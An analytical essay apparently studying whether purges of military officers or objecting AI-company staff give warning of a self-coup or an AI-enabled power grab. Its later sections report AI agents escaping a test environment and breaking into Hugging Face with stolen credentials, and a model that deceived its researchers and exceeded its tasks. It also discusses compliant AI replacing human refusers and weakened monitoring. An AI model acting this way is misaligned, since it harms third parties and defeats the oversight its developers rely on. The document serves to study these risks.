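The removals continued through 2026. In April, during the war with Iran, Hegseth asked the army's chief of staff, General Randy George, to step down. The Pentagon gave no reason, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Hegseth asks the Army’s top uniformed officer to step down* (2026). *All of the top military leaders who have exited under Hegseth* (Scribner, 2026) also lists the civilian army secretary, Dan Driscoll, who resigned at the end of August.

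The administration has not explained each dismissal, but Hegseth and others have stressed the president's authority to bring in leaders he trusts, according to Axios' *The growing list of military ousters under Trump 2.0* (2025). Hegseth has also argued that the armed forces have too many senior officers. In May 2025 he ordered a 20% cut in four-star officers, which the administration said would promote efficiency. Critics fear the result would be a more politicized force, Fortune (2025) reports.

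It is unclear how far the reduction has gone. CBS News' *Hegseth says generals who "clung to the woke department* (2026) reports that Hegseth said in September 2026 that roughly one in five generals and admirals had already been fired or had their posts abolished. But *Hegseth fires top military planner* (Cook, 2026) says he intends to complete the one-fifth cut by the start of 2027.

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, called the removal of the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency part of a habit of treating intelligence as "a loyalty test". Others thought the administration was targeting officers it believed had risen through diversity policies. The Washington Times (2025) reported interpretations ranging from ordinary downsizing to a political purge, and attributed the speculation partly to the lack of official explanations.

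Critics have particular reason to notice the dismissal of the top lawyers of the army and the air force in February 2025, because these lawyers advise commanders on whether orders are legal. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had previously called military lawyers "roadblocks". A leader who expected to give illegal orders would want them gone, but so would a defense secretary who sincerely believed that they hampered lawful operations.

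Even a single dismissal can be hard to classify. In October 2026 Hegseth removed Lieutenant General Brett Sylvia, the Joint Staff's head of strategy and planning. Cook wrote that the reason was unclear and mentioned an anonymous claim about a lack of confidence. Stewart's *Senior US general fired, accused of leaking classified information* (2026) and CBS News' *Hegseth fires Pentagon's top military planner* (2026), which cited an official, both reported an accusation of leaking. If the accusation is true, the dismissal was disciplinary and would not count as a purge.

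As of early December 2026, no self-coup has followed. More than 21 months have passed since the first removals, longer than any lead time in the table, but the lead time could also be counted from each new dismissal.

### From a purge to a probability

The value of a purge as a warning depends on three numbers. The base rate, *b*, is how often self-coups happen in general. The hit rate, *h*, is the share of self-coups that a purge precedes. The false-alarm rate, *f*, is the share of other years in which a purge happens anyway. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, combines them:

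P(self-coup, given a purge) = *hb* / (*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

The 147 self-coups in Goldsmith's data took place over 73 years. If the world had about 150 states on average in that time, there were roughly 11,000 country-years, so the base rate is about 1.3% per country per year.

No dataset gives the other two numbers for all kinds of government, so they have to be assumed. Suppose that purges precede 60% of self-coups and also occur in 10% of other country-years. Of the 147 self-coups, about 88 would follow a purge. Of the remaining 10,853 country-years, about 1,085 would contain a purge but no self-coup. The probability of a self-coup after a purge would then be 88 in 1,173, or 7.5%. That is nearly six times the base rate, but there would be about twelve false alarms for every self-coup anticipated. If purges occurred in only 3% of other country-years, there would be about 326 false alarms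 and the probability would be 21%.

For dictatorships 3% is probably too low, since Sudduth's data put the yearly rate at 10% and *Purging Militaries* at about 25%. There is no comparable count for democracies, where 3% might be closer. The base rate is also uncertain. Zhu's narrower count of 83 attempts, spread over the same 11,000 country-years, gives about 0.75%. With the hit rate held at 60%, the results are:

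| Purges in other country-years | With Goldsmith's 147 self-coups | With Zhu's 83 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 21% | 13% |
| 10% | 7.5% | 4.4% |
| 25% | 3.1% | 1.8% |

The false-alarm rate matters more than the hit rate because it is less certain. With the false-alarm rate at 10%, raising the hit rate from 30% to 90% increases the estimated probability of a self-coup after a purge only from about 4% to 11%. Researchers would therefore learn more from counting purges in years without a self-coup than from studying another famous self-coup in detail. They could start by matching Goldsmith's events to the purges in *Purging Militaries*, though only for dictatorships between 1965 and 2005.

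The calculation assumes that the purge and the self-coup fall within about a year of each other, but lead times in France and South Korea could be longer. If observers count any purge in the previous two years, and each year has an independent 10% chance of one, the false-alarm rate rises to 19%. The probability of a self-coup after a purge then falls to about 4%, unless the longer window also catches more self-coups.

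A worldwide average may also be the wrong starting point. Zhu finds that presidential democracies and personalist regimes are more prone to self-coup attempts than other systems. A president in conflict with a hostile congress may start from a much higher risk, say 5% a year. If the other assumptions held, a purge would raise that risk to 24%. But presidents in such conflicts probably also dismiss more officials for ordinary political reasons. If purges occurred in 20% of the conflict years without a self-coup, the risk after a purge would be 14%.

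Choosing a comparison is especially difficult for the United States. Chin and Wright write that self-coups typically don't happen in long-established democracies, because these countries have built up civic habits and institutions that protect them. Yet their list of attempts includes Trump's effort to overturn the 2020 election. An observer could reasonably start with an estimate of the risk well below the world average, because the country has a long democratic history, or well above it, because the president's earlier effort is on that list.

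The absence of a purge is only mildly reassuring. With a 60% hit rate and a 10% false-alarm rate, the chance of a self-coup in a year without a purge is still 0.6%, a little under half the base rate.

### Cases chosen because a self-coup followed

France, Peru and South Korea make a purge look like a much better predictor of a self-coup than these figures do, because people remember a purge when a self-coup follows it. Historians study Changarnier's dismissal closely because Louis-Napoleon carried out his self-coup that December. If he had left office quietly in 1852, the dismissal would be a minor episode in a quarrel over who commanded the Paris garrison.

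A study of self-coups alone can at best measure the hit rate, not the false-alarm rate. Its readers may also confuse the share of self-coups that follow purges with the share of purges that lead to self-coups. In the main example above, the first is 60% and the second is 7.5%.

Three examples are also weak evidence about how often purges precede self-coups. If purges preceded only 37% of self-coups, three self-coups picked at random would all have followed a purge about one time in twenty. These three weren't picked at random, and an author looking for purges before self-coups will choose Peru in 1992 and leave out Peru in 2022.

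Knowing the outcome also changes what people count as a purge. An investigator who looks back over the twenty months before a self-coup will nearly always find that some senior officer retired early, lost a promotion or changed jobs. Yoon's October 2023 reshuffle would probably look routine to someone who didn't know that he declared martial law in December 2024. In a fairer test, researchers would classify personnel changes in many countries without knowing which countries later had a self-coup.

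Witnesses are subject to the same effect. After the coup, Tocqueville claimed that he had clearly seen it coming, but his forecast in January 1851 was much less confident. He may have learned a great deal in the autumn. The January conversation survives only because Senior wrote it down, and most witnesses have no such record to check their memories against. Within days of Yoon's declaration, Chin and Wright wrote that it had come "with little warning", although the opposition had publicly predicted it. Nobody had much reason to remember those predictions until they came true.

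One bias in the opposite direction would make purges seem less informative than they are. If a legislature reacts to a purge by protecting itself, and the president then gives up his plan for a self-coup, the purge will look like a false alarm. Such cases are almost impossible to identify, since the president would deny that he had planned anything.

### Details that sharpen the signal

A detail of a purge helps predict a self-coup if it is common before self-coups and rare in other purges. An official reason is little help, because almost every purge comes with one, and the reasons given before self-coups, such as wartime needs in Peru, sound much like those given at other times.

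Changes to tenure rules are among the clearer signs of a coming self-coup. A president may dismiss a general simply because he thinks him incompetent, but that does not explain a decree allowing the general's successor to stay indefinitely. Such a decree is also public and dated. However, a long war can be a genuine reason to change the rules, and Louis-Napoleon and Yoon both launched self-coups without changing them.

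Changes in the posts around the capital matter because self-coups usually take place there. By December 1851 Louis-Napoleon had replaced everyone who controlled force in Paris, and Yoon's choices included the head of the Capital Defense Command. Cook's list of American posts does not include the command of the troops around Washington. In China, Lin and colleagues found the heaviest losses among the regional commands in the south, far from Beijing. Officers near a capital also rotate for ordinary reasons, so these changes are a useful sign mainly when someone leaves early or several linked posts change hands together.

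Dismissing someone who has already refused an order is probably the strongest evidence, because it connects the dismissal directly to an order the leader might give again. It is also the hardest to observe. In South Korea, Shin's reported opposition to martial law became public only after the attempt, though Parisians knew what Changarnier had resisted because he forbade political demonstrations by soldiers in a published order. The two American military lawyers had jobs that required them to object to illegal orders, but that is not the same as being known to have refused a particular one. A government also has good reason to dismiss an officer who defies lawful orders or, like Changarnier, proposes to lock up the president.

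The size of a purge is a poor predictor of a self-coup. A single well-chosen retirement may be enough to prepare for one, and Xi has removed dozens of officers even though he has no independent legislature to overthrow.

Suppose that a particular detail, such as a change in tenure rules, appears in 20% of the purges that precede self-coups and in 5% of other purges. Both figures are invented for illustration. The detail would then appear in about 18 of the 88 purges before self-coups and about 54 of the 1,085 others, so a purge with this detail would have about a 24% probability of preceding a self-coup, compared with 7.5% for all purges. Adding more details would raise the probability further, but by less than multiplying their separate effects suggests, because a ruler who changes tenure rules is also more likely to replace the commanders near the capital. An observer who raised the alarm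 only on seeing the first detail would have warned of about 18 of the 147 self-coups and missed the other 129.

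## How outsiders learned when AI companies lost or dismissed objecting staff

No evidence links any of the departures and dismissals described here to a plan to seize power. Most of the people involved thought their employers were developing AI too fast or too carelessly, and a few objected to a particular customer. None of them is known to have refused an order like those that Louis-Napoleon or Yoon gave. Their cases are useful only for showing how outsiders found out that someone had gone, how long it took, and how much they could learn about the reason.

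### The staff letter of November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. By the end of the following Monday, 747 of the company's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit and join Microsoft, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). They demanded that the three directors who were holding out reverse the decision and resign. Altman returned later that week.

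The staff of an AI company evidently have great power when nearly all of them act together, and the public could follow this dispute as it happened. But OpenAI's employees used that power to bring back a chief executive, not to resist one. Signing was also fairly safe, because OpenAI could hardly have dismissed 97% of its employees and the signatories expected to find work at Microsoft. Three or four people objecting on their own lack that protection.

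### The end of OpenAI's superalignment team

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, had voted as a board member to dismiss Altman. Six months later, on 14 May 2024, he announced that he was leaving. Jan Leike, who led the superalignment team with him, then posted "I resigned", as Fortune (2024) reported the next morning. OpenAI had set up the team in 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems more capable than all humans combined.

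Leike gave his reasons on X that Friday, writing that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI did not publicly contest the complaint. According to Quartz, Altman replied that he appreciated Leike's work, agreed that there was "a lot more to do", and said the company was committed to doing it.

Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reported on the same Friday that OpenAI was moving the team's work into its other research groups. The company said this had begun "weeks ago". If so, the change started while both leaders were still in their jobs, and outsiders learned of it only after both had left.

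The team's shortage of computing power had stayed hidden for longer. On 21 May, Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had never kept its promise to give the team 20% of its computing power. Five people familiar with the team's work supported Leike's account and said access had worsened after the board's clash with Altman in November. The shortage had therefore been getting worse for about half a year when the head of the team resigned and made it public.

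A company can sideline a team like this without dismissing anyone or changing anyone's job title. OpenAI may only have wanted the computing power for products, with no wish to weaken the team, and that would fit Leike's complaint just as well.

Other safety researchers left one at a time, and few of them were well known outside the field. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit in April, told Fortune (2024) in August of a wider exodus. The magazine listed eight more people who had left, including John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders. The list doesn't prove that each of them objected to something, since people with their skills receive many offers. It does suggest that outsiders needed a former insider to recognize a pattern in departures that had become public over the preceding months.

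### Exit agreements that restricted criticism

Until May 2024, former OpenAI employees also had a strong financial reason to keep quiet. On 17 May, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox on the agreement the company gave departing staff. In the passage that Willison (2024) quotes, she wrote that it forbade them from ever criticizing OpenAI or even acknowledging the agreement. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the terms could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

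Altman responded the next day. He said that the company had never used the clause and that he had not known about it, according to Getahun's *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*. In a post quoted in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he took the blame and wrote that the matter had left him "genuinely embarrassed".

On 23 May, six days after Piper's article, OpenAI wrote to its former employees to say it would not cancel anyone's vested equity, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the company also released most of them from the ban on criticism.

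The clause could have deterred criticism even if OpenAI never enforced it, because the threat alone could keep people quiet. It also meant that outsiders could not tell from a former employee's silence whether that person had left happily or in alarm. Signatories could not mention the agreement, so they could not warn reporters to allow for it. Kokotajlo had left without signing, so he was one of the few who could speak freely.

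In June 2024, more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published an open letter asking for better protection for whistleblowers. They argued that AI companies have strong financial reasons to avoid effective oversight, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024).

### Google's dismissals over a cloud contract

The employees Google dismissed in April 2024 had already made their objection public. They held sit-ins at offices in New York and California against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract for Google and Amazon to supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. Police arrested nine of them, and a day later Google dismissed 28 people. No Tech for Apartheid, the campaign behind the protest, later said the total was about 50.

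Google said everyone it dismissed had taken part in disrupting its offices. The campaign answered that some of them had only been bystanders. Outsiders could not easily check either claim, but within about a day they knew about the dismissals and what the protest was about. Changarnier's objection had also been public.

The sit-ins also gave Google an ordinary reason to dismiss staff, since most employers would fire people who occupied an office and refused to leave. It is unclear how many of the protesters worked on the Project Nimbus contract. If few did, Google lost hardly anyone whose cooperation the project needed.

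### Resignations that people announced themselves

A person who resigns in protest can usually choose when the public hears about it. In February 2026, for example, safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly left their jobs within a single week (Barrett 2026, *AI safety shake-up*).

A resignation that September drew much more attention. On 9 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned because he feared that AI could cause human extinction. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, points out that, unlike in earlier resignations, important members of Anthropic's staff publicly endorsed his view and stayed in their jobs. Since they did so publicly, they presumably did not expect Anthropic to dismiss them.

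Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* that chief executives of leading AI companies called for a slowdown in the days around Coxon's post. Coxon and the executives seem to have disagreed less about whether AI is dangerous than about whether to keep building it in the meantime.

David Robinson had spent three and a half years at OpenAI and had written the safety reports for 12 product launches. In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026, he argued that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI in particular moved too quickly from one launch to the next. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) adds that he blamed the company's culture rather than a missing rule. He also told NPR that the culture was "broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead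 David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*).

OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. OpenAI and Robinson could both be right, because a company can add safeguards while its staff become less careful in using them. Outsiders can often see the safeguards, but they depend on people like Robinson to learn about the culture.

Even a senior safety leader can leave a post without outsiders noticing if nobody announces it. In 2025 Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who led the OpenAI team responsible for catastrophic risks, moved to another job in the company. The newsletter Obsolete reports that the move became known weeks later, when he wrote on LinkedIn that he was now an intern and back to building things. He mentioned no disagreement, and there may have been none. But someone who had lost an argument and didn't want to discuss it might have written much the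 same post.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI in autumn 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from a test environment. They had used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to get information they needed for a task. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and METR published its report in late August.

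About a month later OpenAI dismissed three of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact in the investigation, and Mikita Balesni had also worked on it. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager on the safety team, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

On 8 October Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. Their main technical concern was monitorability, the ability to check what a model is doing by reading the reasoning it writes out as it works. Korbak had looked into why this had become harder with OpenAI's Astra models, and Balesni had been trying to get several companies to promise not to make it harder still. The three wanted OpenAI to avoid any development that would further reduce monitorability. They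 did not describe refusing an order.

The public learned of the dismissals from The Wall Street Journal on 1 October, within a few days of the event. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) notes that the first version of the story named nobody. The newspaper added the names later, citing anonymous sources. Four other outlets based their reports on the Journal's story, so the apparently wide coverage came from one newsroom. The researchers wrote that they had not told the press and would have preferred to avoid publicity. If nobody else had talked to the Journal, outsiders might have learned much less, or learned it much later.

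OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", but did not disclose what the information was. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that on 9 October the company called the matter a "breach of trust" and denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns.

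Each researcher gave a different account of what had gone wrong. Korbak said OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that it had dismissed him for how he had communicated with METR, which he considered his job. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out. Balesni said he had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them and had kept his managers informed. He believes the company dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

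Wang said OpenAI's reason was her access to an executive's email. The company had given her this access for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the company's IT staff to remove it, but they did not. In the letter, the three wrote that she had once opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

They also denied being the source of a 1 September article in The Information, a technology news site, about the difficulty of monitoring the newest Astra model. They pointed out that the article had harmed their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. They had also heard rumors about a shared memo from the board, which OpenAI had never raised with them.

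The two sides' accounts overlap more than their tone suggests. Wang agrees that she opened the email, and Korbak and Balesni agree that they talked a great deal to people outside the company. According to Korbak and colleagues, OpenAI was still writing its rules for such contacts during the investigation. Under unfinished rules like these, an employee can easily make an honest mistake, and an employer who wants to be rid of someone can easily find a violation.

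As with General Sylvia, the dismissal of the three was not a purge if the accusation is true. Fortune mentions an earlier case at OpenAI, which had reportedly fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner for leaking before Sutskever and Leike left in 2024. Accusations of leaking are hard for outsiders to check, because an employer can withhold the details by saying they are secret.

Later in October, OpenAI was reported to have checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who then worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, presents this alongside the researchers' statement that they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company. Leakers use disappearing messages, but so do many people who are careful with sensitive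 work. Since the messages are gone, they can't show whether the researchers were leaking or just being careful.

On 29 October twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman about the dismissals. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was a reason to fire them. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, and requested answers by 13 November. A letter from individual members, unlike a subpoena, does not oblige a company to reply.

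The dismissals may make later objections harder to see. The three wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak, and Wang said that the company had pushed out others before them in suspicious circumstances. The three are not neutral, and NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputes their account. According to the letter, 394 employees had put their names to a petition called Pacing the Frontier before the dismissals.

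### Objections that led to no departure

The House Democrats also cited a New York Times report of an earlier objection. Months before the agents broke into Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees had warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. OpenAI's 31 August reply to an earlier letter from Casar did not mention these warnings.

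The objection failed without anyone having to leave, so an observer counting departures would have missed it. Outsiders would probably not have learned of it if the agents had not escaped. Constantin reports that on the day of the lawmakers' letter, OpenAI announced a test of its new monitoring system on a replay of the incident. The system flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead. The company presumably meant this as reassurance, but the result also suggests that the two employees were right about what better monitoring could do.

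A safety objection prevailed at OpenAI in September 2026. On 28 September the company confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due in October. The model had failed its alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. According to Wall Street Journal reporting summarized by Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, the model disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers, and went beyond its assigned tasks during the tests.

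OpenAI gave up something valuable, because it had expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. But a model that deceives its own developers would also be hard to sell, so OpenAI had some commercial reason to be cautious. The decision came in the same week as the report of the three dismissals, though nobody has shown a connection between the two. The decision counts against the broadest version of the researchers' complaint, that OpenAI generally puts its short-term interests ahead of safety.

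The company attributed the decision to test results, not to a dispute among its staff. Somebody had to run those tests, report an unwelcome result and perhaps argue for it, but people who win such an argument keep their jobs and have little reason to write about it in the press. The public record therefore probably makes internal objections look less successful than they are, although it also omits overruled objections like that of the two employees. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, about a month after the shelved model's planned launch.

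## Whether a purge of objecting AI staff would be seen in advance

Outsiders usually learned why AI researchers had left from the researchers themselves or from colleagues who chose to talk. Outsiders have more information when a general leaves, because governments name their senior commanders publicly, laws often set the rules for officers' promotion and retirement, and legislators may question a nominee. Much less of this applies to objecting AI staff, meaning employees or officials who build, secure or oversee AI systems and who resist removing safeguards or helping with an illegitimate use. A leader might not need to dismiss such people if AI systems could do their work.

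### What outsiders can observe

The table compares the armed forces of a democracy with three settings where objecting AI staff might work.

| | Armed forces | AI company | Agency using bought AI | Classified AI project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointments | Public for senior commands | Public for executives, rarely for others | Public for agency heads | Often secret |
| Promotion and tenure | Rules in law | Company's choice | Civil service rules for permanent staff | Little that outsiders can check |
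| Hearings | Often for ministers and top officers | None | Often for agency heads | At most for the minister in charge |
| People whose cooperation is needed | A few commanders and many soldiers | Possibly a handful | Officials and some of the supplier's staff | Possibly a handful |
| Reporters | Defense correspondents | Technology reporters, who follow famous names | Political reporters | None with access |
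| Secrecy | Covers plans more than posts | Confidentiality agreements and trade secrets | Supplier may keep no record of use | Criminal penalties for disclosure |
| Ordinary explanations for a removal | Retirement, rotation | Reorganization, a better job, a leak inquiry | Efficiency, automation | Reassignment, loss of a clearance |

Promotion rules help outsiders notice unusual appointments because they create expectations about who will be promoted. Hermoza's rise in Peru stood out because seniority favored other generals. An AI company has no order of seniority and can fill a post overnight, so outsiders would rarely know whom it had passed over.

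Hearings are of limited use for spotting a purge because they usually concern the new appointee, not the person dismissed. An American president can dismiss a general without a hearing, but the Senate has to confirm the successor, so senators can ask about the dismissal then. Korean lawmakers used a confirmation hearing to warn of martial law. When members of Congress wanted to know why OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, they had no confirmation hearing to use and could only send a letter, with no guarantee of a reply.

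The number of people involved probably matters most. Yoon's generals passed on his orders, but he also needed hundreds of soldiers to act on them. Changing how an AI model behaves may take only a few people with the right access, plus the silence of any colleagues who could notice and object. No AI company appears to publish how many people that is, but if it is five or six, a purge might consist of two departures.

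Defense correspondents keep track of military posts, so they ask questions when one is left empty. Technology reporters tend to follow individuals instead. The most famous AI researchers get as much attention as any general, but the engineer who reviews changes to a model's safeguards may be unknown outside the company, so reporters could miss that engineer's dismissal.

Military removals can also stay hidden, as Beck's resignation did for more than ten weeks in 1938. A general's absence is still easier to detect, because outsiders know that the post exists and should be filled.

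### Replacing potential refusers with AI

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025) gives the main argument that a leader could do without a purge. Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, and this dependence spreads power through society. Sufficiently advanced AI would end it by letting a leader replace these people with systems loyal only to him. The argument concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and cyberattack. Forethought wrote that such AI would need to be much more capable than the systems that existed at the time.

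In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company builds an AI system to replace senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some of the engineers want additional ethical limits, but managers successfully argue that these would harm productivity. The system will then follow unethical but legal instructions, including some that could later make a coup possible. Outsiders would have no dismissal to notice, because the engineers would only have lost what looked like an ordinary argument about productivity. Productivity might even have been the managers' only concern.

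Forethought points out that leaders benefit from loyal AI systems whether or not they intend to seize power. A company might automate the work of people who might refuse to help seize power, simply to save money, and someone might take advantage of their absence years later.

Tom Davidson, one of the three researchers, says in a 2025 AXRP interview, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, that a leader who needs human supporters has to give them an ideology or some other plausible justification. If AI systems did the work, he would need fewer supporters and could say less. Outsiders would then lose another source of warning, since leaders seeking support for a seizure of power often attack the legislature or the courts in public first, as Fujimori did.

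A variant of the six-commander example shows how automation might replace a purge. Suppose a company can't remove a safeguard unless six engineers cooperate, and each would do so with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The chance that all six cooperate is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. If AI systems that always comply take over the work of four, only two engineers can still block the change, and the chance that it goes through rises to 0.8², or 64%. The other four may keep their jobs and titles, but they can no longer stop the change by refusing.

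The AI systems might also refuse, because developers train current models to turn down some requests. But copies of one model are likely to make the same decision. If four engineers each had an independent 50% chance of cooperating, all four would cooperate only about 6% of the time. Four copies of a model that always decided alike would all comply half the time if each had a 50% chance of complying. A developer can also change a model's trained refusals without leaving any public record. The people whose refusal would then matter most are those who could make that change and those who would find out about it.

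### How far automation has gone

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has published the most detailed figures on how much of this work AI already does. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company estimated that Claude led about 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised. More than 90% of the work involved at least close collaboration with AI, but none of the measured work was done without people.

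These are rough estimates. Anthropic listed tasks from its internal records for July, Claude studied how staff did each one, and a separate Claude model graded how automated each task was. The direction is clear even if the grades are too high.

As long as people supervise the work, some could still refuse or raise the alarm, but there may be few supervisors. IT之家 also reports that Anthropic's automated monitoring flags about 100,000 conversation records a week for a further check, and that roughly 50 of the most serious reach human reviewers. Anyone who wanted to misuse the company's AI agents would have more to fear from those reviewers than from most other employees.

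Counting departures would miss a shift like this, because staff could lose most of their power to obstruct while nearly all of them still worked there. If 15% of a team left every year and the company replaced none of them, the team would take more than four years to lose half its members. Claude's share of the work rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months.

### Evidence that companies withhold

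According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, only evidence from inside companies can show how much AI is speeding up AI development; public benchmarks can't. Outsiders therefore depend on what companies publish and on the few evaluators they let in.

Two reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report show how much a public report can leave out. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), who work at the nonprofit METR, used the company's internal version. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low, but examples withheld from the public version led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review and did neither, so readers learned that these examples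 existed but not what they were.

The second gap concerned the pace of automation. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the public version as stating that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was also just below two, but the company added that the speedup might plausibly have passed that level. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

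METR staff also spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic between August and October. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes what METR could publish. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before late 2025, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

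Anthropic gave outsiders more access than it had to, and none of this suggests that it was hiding a purge. But a company could give the same commercial reason for withholding how many people can change a model's safeguards, and the reason might be sincere. Outsiders would then be unable to tell whether the company was protecting a trade secret or concealing a warning sign.

### Why a purge might come out anyway

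Dismissed AI researchers are in a much better position to talk than dismissed officers, because they can often take their experience to a rival company, while a general can't take his to a rival army. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, a later article, cites AI researchers' salaries as evidence of their bargaining power. A researcher with several job offers risks less by speaking out and is harder to silence with a threat to withhold her pay.

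Researchers at different companies also know one another, and many have large followings online, so one post can reach reporters within minutes. The three OpenAI researchers had not wanted publicity, but The Wall Street Journal reported their dismissal within days.

These advantages mainly belong to prominent researchers. A security engineer with no following and a work visa tied to her employer may find it much harder to speak out. Staff will also lose bargaining power if AI can do more of their work. OpenAI's staff could force the board to take Altman back in 2023 partly because the company could not operate without them.

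Two state laws provide for more formal disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks describing how they manage serious risks and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

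These laws let outsiders compare a company's written commitments from year to year and learn about some accidents. California's whistleblower protections may also encourage an objector to come forward. But neither law requires a company to report that an objector has left, or that an AI system now does her work. A deliberate and orderly change to what a model refuses to do might not count as an incident.

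Companies sometimes disclose more than the law requires. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi discusses several awkward admissions in Anthropic's August report, including a case of unmonitored and unrestricted AI agents with access to sensitive resources. Outsiders most need disclosure from a company planning something illegal, but such a company would presumably be less candid.

If a leader dismissed well-known objectors, the public would probably learn of it roughly as quickly as it learns of a general's dismissal, though it might learn less about the reason. Outsiders might well not notice if the leader removed obscure staff or automated their work.

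### An AI company

An AI company's chief executive holds no public office, so he can't carry out a self-coup. He could help a president with one by supplying AI without the usual safeguards, or he could attempt a coup of his own, which Forethought also considers a serious risk.

The lead time would depend on how the company carried out the purge. If it dismissed several known objectors, outsiders would probably hear within days or weeks, leaving them whatever time remained before the attempt. That time could be short because a company can put an altered model to work immediately, whereas a new commander needs time to learn which of his officers will obey. If the company shifted the objectors' work to AI, outsiders would see no removals and the lead time would be zero.

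Many people would believe a warning that the company had become careless about safety, because departing staff have often made that complaint. Far fewer would believe that it was preparing to help someone seize power. The company could say that the objectors had leaked information or delayed products, and either might be true. Colleagues who still worked there would be the most persuasive witnesses, but they would also risk the most by speaking.

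A false warning would also hurt the objectors. If a researcher publicly accused her employer of plotting a coup and turned out to be wrong, rival employers might no longer want her. A narrower complaint about monitoring or testing would be safer for her, but outsiders would then have to infer the larger danger themselves.

### A government agency using bought AI

Illegal use of AI that an agency buys from a company requires officials to use the system or let others use it, and may also require the supplier's staff to relax its safeguards. Forethought notes in its 2025 report that a government can't change a supplier's terms of service on its own. A demand for looser terms therefore alerts people outside the government, some of whom may object publicly. According to Forethought's later article, a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War had already drawn Congress's attention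 to autonomous weapons and surveillance.

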